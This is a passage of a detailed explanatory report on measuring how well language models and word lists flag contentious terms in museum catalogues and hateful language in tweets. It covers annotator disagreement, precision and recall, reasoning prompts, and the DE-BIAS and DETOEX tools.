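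Such narrow results can change from one panel to another. If 60% of a community considers a post derogatory, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five will still judge it "not derogatory" about 32% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against the majority labels. Its accuracy was 94% on the unanimous tweets, 81% on the four-to-one splits and 60% on the three-to-two splits. Mixtral-8x7B, which the DE-BIAS team chose in 2024, scored 82% on the unanimous tweets and 57% on the three-to-two splits.

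A person would do little better on these hard cases by the same measure. By definition, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches the majority on 80% of the four-to-one splits and 60% of the three-to-two splits, and GPT-4o's figures are almost identical. The comparison slightly favours the panel member, whose own vote helped to form the majority. A score of 60% on the three-to-two splits is therefore weak evidence of how well a model understands offensive language.

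However, the models were biased towards calling tweets offensive. When a narrow majority of annotators considered a tweet inoffensive, the models agreed only 46% of the time. The models also tended to repeat their answers when the researchers varied the randomness setting, even on tweets that had divided the annotators, so a model's consistency is not evidence that people would agree with it.

More recent models still make more mistakes where people disagree. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them as sexist or not. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, and two smaller classifiers trained on the comments were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments the annotators disagreed on, compared with 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. When GPT-5.6 Terra was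 wrong, it had usually labelled a comment sexist when the majority had not, for example religious advice about the hijab. The trained classifiers more often missed sexism that people had recognised.

### One standard or a range of judgements

One way to deal with disagreement is to choose a standard and apply it consistently. A museum website has to decide whether to display a warning beside a word, and visitors can challenge a written rule more easily than a collection of opinions. The DE-BIAS vocabulary follows this approach. Its editors consulted community members and then settled on a single description of each term.

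The Arabic study gives this approach some support. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators a definition of sexism, with examples and contrasting pairs of comments. On 450 clear test comments, the annotators gave the expected answer 98% of the time on average. When they unknowingly labelled a comment twice, they repeated their first answer 93% of the time. They were evidently careful, yet they disagreed on 34% of the comments in the collection. According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, low agreement is also common in German hate speech research that uses detailed guidelines.

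A single standard also favours some people's judgement over others'. Given the same instructions, one of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%. GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of the two stricter annotators on 83% to 85% of the Moroccan test comments, but matched the third's on only 73%. The *IYKYK* results show that using annotators from the targeted group does not avoid this problem, because a majority within the group can still outvote people whom the word hurts.

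The alternative is to keep each person's label and report how opinions are distributed. A curator could then distinguish a term that everyone rejects from one that divides readers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing human annotators with models can hide differences of opinion.

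But some dissenting labels come from misunderstanding. Someone who doesn't know that the f-word can mean a cigarette in Britain has misread the post, and their label shouldn't count as a different perspective. Three or five labels are also too few to estimate what a whole community thinks. Even with a range of opinions, someone still has to choose how many objections are enough for a warning.

Researchers have tried to build annotators' disagreement into their models. They can train a classifier on the proportion of votes, so that a comment with two votes out of three has a target of 67%, or train it to predict each annotator's answer separately. *Weak Ensemble Learning from Multiple Annotators for Subjective Text Classification* (2025) combines several simple predictors that reflect different annotators' labels, and the method beat strong alternatives on four test collections. In *Using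 LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) found that language models predicted the majority's view of a word well but struggled to predict what share of annotators would find it hateful.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared these approaches with ordinary majority labels. Classifiers trained on vote proportions predicted the majority about as well. Their predictions were usually closer to the annotators' votes on divisive comments but further from them on unanimous ones. GPT-5.6 Terra needed no training, only a changed question that asked how many of three annotators would call the comment sexist. Across the three dialects, this change reduced the average gap between the predicted and actual share of votes from 23 to 20 percentage points, and the model also predicted the majority slightly better.

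Even so, GPT-5.6 Terra could not reliably predict which comments would divide people. In pairs of one divisive and one unanimous comment, its predicted votes identified the divisive one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model based on word frequencies did equally well.

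## How much more accurate is the model than string matching?

In the DE-BIAS team's own test, published in 2025, readers agreed with 70% of the flags from string matching alone and 87% of those that remained after the name filter and the language model. These figures don't measure how many correct flags the model discarded, but a 2026 study of Dutch newspapers provides the data to calculate this for two other models.

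### The DE-BIAS test set

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested the tool on about 3,700 texts, most of which they had found by string matching. They balanced the texts across the vocabulary so that common terms would not crowd out rare ones. 145 participants cast more than 10,000 votes, and the organisers settled close votes.

According to the DE-BIAS project's sustainability plan, the voting campaigns took place in the summer of 2024. For the Italian texts, Europeana announced a two-hour workshop on 25 September where participants would assess the tool's results on a crowdsourcing platform. People who check a program's output may be more likely to agree with it than people who read an unmarked text. If so, the campaigns made both string matching and the full tool look somewhat more precise than they are.

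Each text received roughly three votes on average, so many disputed texts must have split two to one or close to it. The reference answers for these texts depend partly on the organisers, who probably knew how the vocabulary described the term. Their involvement makes the answers more consistent, but also brings them closer to the project's own view.

Balancing the terms gives rare terms more weight in the test, but the result may not match what an institution sees in its own catalogue. Suppose a collection has one common term with 9,000 matches, half of them correct, and nine rare terms with 100 matches each, 95% of them correct. A test with the same number of texts for each term would give a precision of about 0.91. Precision in the collection would be 0.54, because most of the matches come from the common term.

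### What each filter adds

The team ran the tool with each filter switched on and off, a procedure called ablation.

| Version of the tool | Precision |
|---|---|
| String matching alone | 0.70 |
| String matching and name filter | 0.71 |
| String matching and language model | 0.86 |
| String matching, name filter and language model | 0.87 |

The language model accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The name filter adds one percentage point with or without the model, and a difference that small could easily have changed with a different sample of texts. The filter might help more in collections with many personal names, such as indexes of soldiers or passengers.

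String matching is already fairly accurate here because most of the terms are unambiguous and the editors had excluded some troublesome ones. It would have been less accurate with a cruder list, leaving more errors for the model to correct.

To raise precision from 0.71 to 0.87, the model must have removed at least 184 of every 1,000 flags. If the ambiguous terms, which make up about a quarter of the vocabulary, also produced about a quarter of the matches, the model rejected roughly three out of four matches it judged. In that case, most uses of the ambiguous terms in the test must have been harmless, which supports the editors' decision to mark them.

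The language model improves accuracy but makes the tool much slower. Its speed fell from 15,112 to 813 characters a second, so the project's collection of 690 million characters would take about 10 days to process instead of 13 hours. For a museum with 50,000 records of average length, the job would take about two and a half hours instead of eight minutes, which hardly matters if the museum may run it only once a year.

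The choice of model also affects speed. In 2024, Menis and Liartis tested models on the team's graphics card and measured 336 tokens a second for the smallest, which had 1.6 billion parameters, and 88 for a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B. They chose Mixtral because it gave the best results of the models that fitted on the card.

### What the precision figure hides

Consider 1,000 flags that have passed the name filter, of which 710 are correct. The language model could raise precision to 0.87 in very different ways:

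| | No correct flags lost | 71 correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags kept | 710 | 639 |
| False flags kept | 106 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Share of correct flags kept | 100% | 90% |

The model could lose even more correct flags and still have the same precision, as long as it also removed enough false ones. If recall counts only the contentious uses that string matching had found, the 1,000 unfiltered flags have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.83. At that precision, the model raises F1 only if it keeps at least 79% of the 710 correct flags, losing no more than about 150.

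Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues do not report recall, so their results do not show which side of this line the model falls on. *D4.2 Evaluation of the DE-BIAS tool* (Rose, 2024) refers readers to two other project reports for precision and recall results, so the team may have measured more than it published in the paper.

A practical reason for putting precision first is that measuring recall for a whole collection requires people to read unflagged records and look for what the tool missed. Contentious terms are rare in catalogues. The tool has added only about one annotation per hundred records, so people would have to read about 10,000 random records to find a hundred relevant ones. Even then, they would have very few examples of any single term.

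The team also worried more about false flags than about missed terms. Menis and Liartis warned that string matching could "flood" the output with false positives, even with the name filter. The tool drops a flag by default after an unclear answer, which favours precision over recall. That default is reasonable for a public website, where every visitor to a record can see a false flag but nobody notices a missing one. It is less suitable for a curator who wants to review every possible problem in a collection before an exhibition.

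The overall figure also combines flags that the model judged with flags that it never received. The following invented cases both start with 710 correct flags out of 1,000 and end with a precision of 0.87:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous terms, which the model does not judge | 650 correct, 100 false | 690 correct, 60 false |
| Ambiguous terms before the model | 60 correct, 190 false | 20 correct, 230 false |
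| Ambiguous terms after the model | 50 correct, 5 false | 15 correct, 45 false |
| Precision for all terms | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Precision for ambiguous terms | 0.91 | 0.25 |

In case A, an archivist could trust nearly every flag the model approved. In case B, three quarters of those flags would be wrong. The paper doesn't report a separate score for ambiguous terms, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

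The team's released data might settle both questions. Someone could rerun the tool on the test texts, count the correct flags the model removes, and use the vocabulary's markers to separate the ambiguous terms. The result would still not include contentious language that string matching missed, since the test set consists mostly of matches.

### Seven models in five languages

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also compared seven language models in each of the five languages. Precision was high in French and Italian with every model but ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 in Dutch.

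Few French and Italian terms are ambiguous, so the tool rarely uses the model in these languages and most flags stay in place whatever the model answers. The high French and Italian scores are therefore not evidence that the models understand these languages especially well. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 matches are ambiguous, that 40 of those 100 are correct, and that 95% of the other 900 are correct. A model that always answered "yes" would give a precision of 0.90, and a perfect model would give 0.95. If 600 of the matches were ambiguous, and the proportion correct in each group stayed the same, always answering "yes" would give 0.62 and a perfect model would give 0.97.

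Dutch is closer to the second situation, so its scores are more informative about the models. More than half of the remaining Dutch flags were wrong with the weakest model, compared with about a quarter with the best. An institution with Dutch records therefore has more reason to test several models than one with Italian records, and the average for all languages is not a reliable guide for either. In October 2024, test users had also found that the tool wrongly flagged the colours of clothes in Dutch text, an error that Rose reports was fixed by December.

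A model with 24 billion parameters did no better than models with 8 billion. Compression is one likely reason. In the 2024 tests by Menis and Liartis, a 12-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter used 95% of the graphics card's memory. A 24-billion-parameter model would fit on that card only if the team compressed it by storing its parameters less precisely, while an 8-billion-parameter model would fit uncompressed. Menis and Liartis noted that researchers had not established whether a compressed large model is better than an uncompressed small one.

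Training data may also matter. For their 2024 tests, Menis and Liartis mostly chose models from Mistral AI and Stability AI because these had been trained on more varied multilingual text than others, such as Meta's Llama models. A small model trained on a lot of Dutch text could outperform a larger one trained on little.

Ranking by precision can also underrate a good model. A model that answers "yes" only in the most obvious cases will keep few false flags and score highly, even if it discards many correct flags. If another model recognises more of the difficult contentious uses, its precision may barely rise, and can fall if it also keeps a few more false flags. Without recall, the results cannot show whether the 24-billion-parameter model was no better or had a strength that the test did not measure.

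### Precision and recall on old Dutch newspapers

In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026) tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, on the passages that Brate and colleagues had collected from old Dutch newspapers. Removing unreliable annotators and illegible passages left 2,090 passages. Each contains a listed word, so string matching would flag them all, but there were only about 24% in which most readers found the word contentious.

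The researchers highlighted the word in each passage and asked whether it was contentious by today's standards. One prompt used the full instructions written for the human annotators, and the other briefly asked whether the word was "potentially offensive, derogatory, or hurtful". Each had a Dutch and an English version. Unlike the DE-BIAS tool, the prompts did not explain why the particular word can offend, so the models had to rely on their training.

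Zhao and colleagues published the shares of correct and incorrect answers for each prompt, which are enough to calculate precision and recall. The table scales these shares to 1,000 passages and covers the prompts that, like the DE-BIAS prompt, asked for a verdict without an explanation.

| Method | Correct flags kept | False flags kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching alone | 240 | 760 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
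| GPT-4o, full instructions in English | 210 | 190 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, full instructions in Dutch | 210 | 210 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, short question in English | 210 | 210 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, short question in Dutch | 220 | 240 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-70B, full instructions in English | 220 | 320 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-70B, full instructions in Dutch | 230 | 340 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
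| Llama-3-70B, short question in English | 150 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-70B, short question in Dutch | 120 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o at least doubled the precision of string matching but lost about one correct flag in ten. Its F1 with the full English instructions was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for string matching. About half of the flags it kept were wrong, so an archivist would still have to check the flagged passages, though there would be far fewer of them.

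Llama's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the full English instructions, it kept 220 correct flags and 320 false ones; with the short English question, it kept 150 and 60. The short question gave much higher precision, but with it Llama discarded more than a third of the passages that readers found contentious. With the short question in Dutch, it discarded half of them. A prompt chosen for high precision may therefore remove many of the passages a team wants to find.

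Zhao and colleagues report accuracy for every prompt, but it is less informative here because deleting every flag would give 76%. The four GPT-4o prompts in the table score between 74% and 78%. With its best prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.51 among the crowd workers and 0.58 among the experts.

With that prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of readers on 84% of all passages and on 92% of the 1,254 passages on which readers were unanimous. This implies about 72% agreement on the passages that divided them. GPT-4o judged passages contentious more often than the readers did for 44 of the 88 words, and less often for only 11.

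The test makes the model's improvement over string matching look larger than it would be with a better word list. "Background", "historical" and "Asian" account for 365 of the 2,090 passages, though they are neutral words that a vocabulary of offensive terms would not normally include. Readers found almost none of these passages contentious, and any competent model can discard such matches.

The proportion of harmless matches also explains why the precision figures from this study are much lower than the 0.87 in the DE-BIAS test. With the full English instructions, GPT-4o kept 88% of correct flags and 25% of false ones. If it did the same with 710 correct and 290 false flags, it would keep about 621 and 73, for a precision of 0.90. Precision would be higher only because a larger share of the original flags were correct. The model would also remove 89 correct flags, few enough that it would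 still improve F1.

Both models in the study are old, and the DE-BIAS results come from models released no later than spring 2025. A more recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), is not directly comparable because its prompt requires models to classify a slur as either reclaimed or derogatory, with no option for an unrelated, harmless meaning. Newer models may well be better at telling a motor race from a supposed human race. They are less likely to eliminate errors on text that readers disagree about, since GPT-5.6 Terra also made far more mistakes on the Arabic comments that had divided annotators.

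### Letting the model find the words itself

Two smaller studies gave models a freer task than judging listed words, and their results suggest that the list is still useful.

Jacas, Winchester and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms*, tested eight models on 64 technical terms, such as "blacklist" and "master/slave". The models received the terms with sample uses and had to identify any harmful or non-inclusive language. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the most terms, 44, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 37. GPT-4 found 35, then 28, then 24 in three attempts with the same prompt.

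The terms appeared in context, but the researchers counted every one as harmful. The test therefore measures only how many terms a model finds. A program that called everything harmful would have scored 64 out of 64, and so would a word list that contained the terms. The study cannot show whether a model is better than string matching at recognising harmless uses, which is the main reason for adding a model.

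The low scores also reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. The database lists "sanity check" and "average user", which many programmers use without thinking them offensive, and the prompt did not explain the objections to them. A model that leaves out "sanity check" may have understood the sentence but applied a different standard. The DE-BIAS prompt avoids some of this uncertainty by giving the model the editors' reasons.

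In *Bias Detection in Cultural Heritage Metadata* (2026), Oddi, Romagna and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 images and captions from the Italian Ministry of Culture's catalogue. They had searched for records with words such as "woman", "slave" and "servant" to increase the chance of finding stereotypes. They first asked the model an open question about whether each caption's language contained any gender or ethnic bias. GPT-4o reported gender bias in 37 captions and ethnic bias in nine.

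Many of these answers were about what the caption described rather than how the writer described it. For a sculpture of a naked woman on a throne, the model objected to the emphasis on her nudity and her bashful gesture. The researchers had asked about the pictures earlier in the same conversation, and the model had found gender bias in all 50, which may have influenced its view of the captions.

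They then gave the model a list of specific signs of bias, each with a description, and asked it to check for them one by one. It found only two instances of gender bias in the captions. The human annotators, a small group of computer scientists and media scholars, had found one. The model's answers to the list and to the open question are not strictly comparable, because the list covered fewer kinds of bias, but the drop from 37 captions to two instances shows how much the number of flags can depend on the definition in the prompt.

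Even with a written definition, the model did not find words reliably. The list of phrases to look for included "persone di colore" (people of colour), and one caption about the painter Leo Putz mentioned festivals of "people of color", in the researchers' English translation. GPT-4o scored the caption zero for every kind of bias. Oddi and colleagues call this a blind spot, although they also report that the human annotators found no ethnic bias in the captions either. String matching would have found the phrase every time, and a person or a model could then have decided whether it was a problem.

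## Does it help to let the model reason and explain?

The DE-BIAS prompt asks for a yes or a no, so the first word the model writes is its verdict. A prompt can instead ask the model to write intermediate steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Each word a model produces depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output, so a sentence about what "race" means in a caption can change the verdict that follows.

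Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues left the reasoning step out of the DE-BIAS tool to keep it fast. The compressed Mixtral model generates 88 tokens a second, so 150 tokens of reasoning take about 1.7 seconds. This adds two days for every 100,000 matches the model judges, but only 14 minutes for a small museum with 500 matches.

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) accepted the extra time. Their system, DETOEX, detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and explains each flag. Two of them had also developed the DE-BIAS tool. They use the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers language that attacks or disparages people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. An outdated catalogue term can be contentious without meeting this definition.

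### A prompt in four steps

Like the DE-BIAS tool, DETOEX reduces words to their dictionary forms and compares them with a vocabulary. The language model then receives the text, the matched term, a description of the term's hateful and neutral uses, and the kind of group it can target. The prompt sets out four steps:

1. Identify which of the described meanings the term has in this text, without yet judging whether it is hateful. If this is very difficult, assume a harmless meaning.
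2. Compare this use with the hateful use in the description, considering both a hateful and a neutral reading.
3. Write "Hateful" or "Non hateful".
4. Explain the verdict in under 100 words, using the wording of the description.

The Greek word "αδελφή", for example, can mean a sister or a nun, but it is also a slur for a gay man. If somebody tweets that their αδελφή starts university tomorrow, the model should write in step 1 that the word means "sister", which leaves little reason to call it hateful in step 3. Only the first two steps can help the model reach its verdict, because the explanation in step 4 comes afterwards.

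The DE-BIAS tool flags unambiguous terms without using the model, but DETOEX sends every match to the model. A term with a single, offensive meaning can therefore get a "Non hateful" verdict. The prompt has extra instructions for quotations, reclaimed slurs and people who describe themselves.

The first version of the prompt had no reasoning steps, and the model tended to flag every occurrence of a term, even when it had a different meaning. Liartis and colleagues added the steps to correct this and report that they "seemed to improve results". They judged this from small samples of output because they had no budget to compare prompts systematically. It is therefore unclear how many false flags the reasoning removed, or whether it also removed correct ones.

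### Tests with and without reasoning

Other researchers have compared reasoned and direct answers more carefully, though not on vocabulary terms with descriptions. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that reasoning significantly improves the detection of implicit abuse such as "He's one of those people". It also cites HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 examples with written explanations, which researchers use to train models. But a model can benefit from explanations during training without writing one for every new text.

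*Tool-MCoT* (2026), a study of hateful memes, has an example closer to the problem of flagged terms. Without reasoning, the model classified a birthday greeting as racist because the greeting used the n-word for a friend. With reasoning and information about the picture from another program, it correctly classified the greeting as harmless. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, and the extra information may have helped as much as the reasoning.

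Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, ran a controlled test on Gab posts. They gave the annotation guidelines to models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and asked what share of annotators would consider each post hateful. A share above half counted as a "hateful" verdict. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average F1 from 0.29 to 0.37. Five labelled examples without reasoning also raised it to 0.37, and examples and reasoning together raised it to 0.41. The best single result, 0.55, came from a model that had examples but did not reason, while the best result with both was 0.47.

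The researchers also tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Across five test collections, which also covered emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, these models were worse than ordinary ones at predicting how annotators split on texts that had divided them. In a sample of 40 texts on which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different predictions, the reasoning model usually relied mainly on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary model took more account of differences in people's backgrounds. Reasoning may therefore be better suited to questions about a word's sense, which usually have one right answer, than to questions about its acceptability.

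*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasoning affects false alarms. The models judged whether messages to chatbots, or the chatbots' replies, were unsafe, a category much broader than hate speech. The table shows averages over nine test sets. The last two columns give recall when the flagging threshold is set high enough that the model flags at most 1% of safe texts.

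| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, direct answer | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained further for this task | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
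| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for every model except the untrained Llama-3-8B. When it answered directly, this model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added only 63 new ones. Since overall accuracy still fell, the model must also have missed many more unsafe texts. Reasoning could also have reduced false flags in DETOEX while causing a similar loss that went unnoticed, because lost correct flags are hard to spot in a small sample.

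Recall at 1% false alarms fell for all six models because reasoning made them overconfident. In one example, the model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. Raising the threshold cannot remove such an error without also removing correct flags. This would be a serious problem for a tool that shows only its most confident flags, but it matters less for DETOEX and the DE-BIAS tool, which accept the model's verdict. Averaging the scores from direct and reasoned answers recovered much of the lost recall, but it takes even more time than reasoning alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, averaging gave 33.0% recall at 1% false alarms and 82.2% accuracy.

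Turning on a model's reasoning mode does not guarantee that it will reason. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning set to medium effort, for a yes-or-no answer on whether the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic. The response contained no reasoning. A prompt like DETOEX's, which requires the model to fill in each step, makes missing reasoning easier to prevent and detect.

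### Vocabularies written with a model's help

In DETOEX, the model compares each use of a term with the term's description, so a mistake in the description can mislead the model even when it reasons carefully. DETOEX took its terms from words labelled derogatory, offensive or vulgar in Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. This produced 11,310 candidates in English, 3,749 in French and 965 in Greek. Many were general insults that do not target a particular group. People removed these from the Greek list by hand, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from February 2025, filtered the English and French lists under human supervision. The final vocabularies have 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries.

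Claude then combined the dictionary definitions of each term into a single description. Two legal experts on hate speech reviewed all the Greek entries but only a tenth of the English and French ones. They were satisfied with more than 90% of that sample, and most of the rest needed only minor corrections. If the sample is representative, up to about 550 of the 5,548 English and French entries may still need correction.

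The English vocabulary is almost 18 times as large as the DE-BIAS one, but its descriptions were not shaped by community sessions. It also depends on how quickly Wiktionary's volunteers notice changes in usage. Liartis and colleagues found that the dictionary did not always reflect recent reclamation, for example of a slur that some trans people now use for themselves. In those cases, Claude's descriptions often presented the reclaimed use as derogatory. A model given such a description may correctly recognise that a trans writer is talking about herself, but the only matching use it finds is labelled derogatory.

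The team corrected some of these descriptions and instructed the model in the prompt to be cautious when members of a group use a word for themselves. The entry for the b-word, for instance, includes its affectionate use among some LGBTQ+ communities and close friends. Where an entry doesn't include such use, its description contradicts that instruction, and the model has to follow one over the other.

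### Combining the word list with a reading of the whole text

A word list cannot catch a tweet that calls all Muslims terrorists without using a slur. DETOEX therefore has a second route, in which the model reads the whole text without a word list and decides whether it attacks anyone because of their identity. The system flags a text if either route flags it. If both do, the model merges the two explanations.

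To test the system, Liartis and colleagues selected 1,600 tweets from existing collections, 600 each in English and Greek and 400 in French. They recruited 18 annotators from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, not hate speech or unsure, and the main test used the label the three leaned towards. The team dropped tweets that received one of each label.

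They ran the system with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with smaller 8-billion-parameter models, Hermes 3 for English and French, and Krikri for Greek. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

| Language and model | Term route | Whole-text route | Combined | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.94, 0.29 | 0.93, 0.76 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.90 |
| English, Hermes 3 | 0.81, 0.36 | 0.87, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.82 |
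| French, Claude | 1.00, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French, Hermes 3 | 0.94, 0.36 | 0.93, 0.53 | 0.92, 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.87, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Greek, Krikri | 0.81, 0.32 | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.84 |

About half of the English tweets were hateful. For every 1,000 tweets, Claude's whole-text route found about 380 of the 500 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 29 others. Adding the term route found another 65 hateful tweets but also added about ten false flags. With Hermes 3, adding the term route raised recall but lowered precision, and F1 stayed at 0.82.

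Only part of the gain with Claude comes from the information in the vocabulary. The whole-text prompt includes an instruction to ignore slurs that are not aimed at a person or group, which deliberately leaves some cases to the term route. Liartis and colleagues also tried a whole-text prompt that covered derogatory terms. They report, without giving figures, that it did slightly better than the original prompt but still worse than the combined system.

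The Greek vocabulary has less than a tenth as many entries as the English one, yet recall on the term route was about the same. A few common slurs probably account for most of the matches in both languages. Liartis and colleagues argue that the vocabulary is most useful for rare and new terms, which the test tweets seldom contain. This is plausible, but it also means their test provides little evidence about most of the 3,904 English entries.

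The researchers measured the term route's recall against all hateful tweets, including those with no listed term, which the route could never have found. Its low recall of 0.29 therefore does not show whether the model discarded many correct matches or almost none. The researchers also give no results for string matching alone, so the test does not show how much the model's four steps improved on a simple word list.

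Another difficulty is that the annotators labelled whole tweets, not individual words. Suppose a Greek tweet mentions the writer's sister and then calls all Muslims terrorists. If the model mistakes "αδελφή" for the slur, its flag still counts as correct because the tweet is hateful for another reason. The DE-BIAS volunteers judged matches with particular terms, so the 0.94 here and the DE-BIAS tool's 0.87 measure different things.

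Precision would also be lower on an ordinary stream of tweets, where hate speech is much rarer than in this sample. If only 50 of 1,000 English tweets were hateful and Claude's error rates stayed the same, the combined system would flag about 45 tweets correctly and 73 incorrectly, a precision of 0.38.

### When the annotators were unsure

Liartis and colleagues also scored the same flags against three other sets of labels, which differ in how they treat borderline tweets. A tweet is borderline if the annotators disagreed or any of them was unsure. These are the results for the combined system with Claude in English:

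| Treatment of borderline tweets | Share of tweets labelled hateful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 50% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Leave them out | 43% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Count them all as hateful | 64% | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Count them all as not hateful | 27% | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Precision falls from 0.92 to 0.47 although the system's output has not changed. The figures imply that, of every 1,000 English tweets, about 270 were clearly hateful, 360 were clearly not and 370 were borderline, meaning that the annotators were divided or unsure. The system flagged about 90% of the clearly hateful tweets, 3% of the clearly harmless ones and 69% of the borderline ones. Half of its flags were therefore on borderline tweets, and whether these count as errors depends on the labelling rule.

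In French, the annotators agreed more often, and the same change of rule lowered precision only from 0.96 to 0.78. In Greek, precision fell from 0.75 to 0.40. Claude also flagged about 15% of the Greek tweets that all three annotators considered harmless, five times the English rate, so disagreement among annotators is not the main reason for the weaker Greek results. Krikri, a much smaller model, flagged about 9% of those tweets.

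The new labels also differed from the source collections' original labels, matching them for 66% of the English tweets, 57% of the French and 72% of the Greek. Earlier researchers had used other definitions, and the Greek collection covered offensive language in general. DETOEX would have scored quite differently against the original labels.

### How good the explanations are

The 18 annotators also rated each explanation from 1 to 5, once for how well it reflected the reasons a text was hate speech and once for how well it was written. The average scores for content were 4.24 for Claude and 3.92 for Hermes 3 in English, and 4.45 and 4.40 in French. In Greek, Claude scored 3.35 and Krikri 3.19. Scores for writing were above 4 in all three languages.

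When annotators gave an explanation a low score, they could choose a reason. In English and Greek, they most often complained of irrelevant information, which made up 53% of the complaints about Claude's English explanations and 69% of those about Hermes 3. In French, the most common complaint was wordiness. Annotators rarely reported incorrect details.

Many of the poor explanations were for wrong flags. Liartis and colleagues observed that the models tended to justify these flags with irrelevant detail, and annotators said some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The order of the steps makes this likely, because the model has already written "Hateful" when it has to explain why in step 4. The explanation can therefore be well written even though the verdict is wrong. The annotators were well placed to notice these problems because they work on online safety and had labelled tweets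 from the same collection. The study did not test whether an explanation would help an ordinary user recognise a wrong flag or make the flag more convincing.

Explanations from small models can also be inconsistent. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model received a toxic text and a reason why it was toxic, and answered that the verdict needed another reason. The researchers classified this response as inconsistent.

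DE-BIAS shows users a description written by editors instead of a generated explanation. The description is the same for every match, so it cannot explain what is wrong with a particular caption. But the editors wrote it before the tool flagged anything, and a reader who sees that it does not fit the caption has good reason to doubt the flag.

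## Can the model tell a quoted or discussed slur from one that is used?

These invented texts all mention the f-word, but none of their writers uses it as an insult:

- A headline: *Coach suspended for calling player a f—*
- A dictionary entry: *f—, noun, offensive: a gay man*
- A victim's report: *He called me a f— and followed me to the bus stop*
- A reply to an insult: *Don't call him a f—, it's cruel*

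A word list flags all four examples, just as it flags *He's a f—*. The word has its offensive meaning in every one, so an issue description that distinguishes the slur from the word for a cigarette helps little. The model has to determine whose attitude the word expresses. In the headline and the victim's report, the writer attributes the word to somebody else. The dictionary entry describes the word itself, and the reply objects to another person's use of it.

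Quotation marks are an unreliable sign of mention. None of these four writers put the slur in quotation marks, and people often leave them out in informal writing. Writers also use them for emphasis or to quote a saying they agree with, and in a museum record they may mark a title. Verbs like "called" are also unreliable, since *I called him a f— and I'd do it again* reports an insult the writer stands by.

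### Early tests on counterspeech

Counterspeech, which challenges hateful or misleading claims, often repeats the words it challenges. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models penalise counterspeech for this repetition. They took hateful statements and experts' replies from existing collections. In one example, the statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the claim to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

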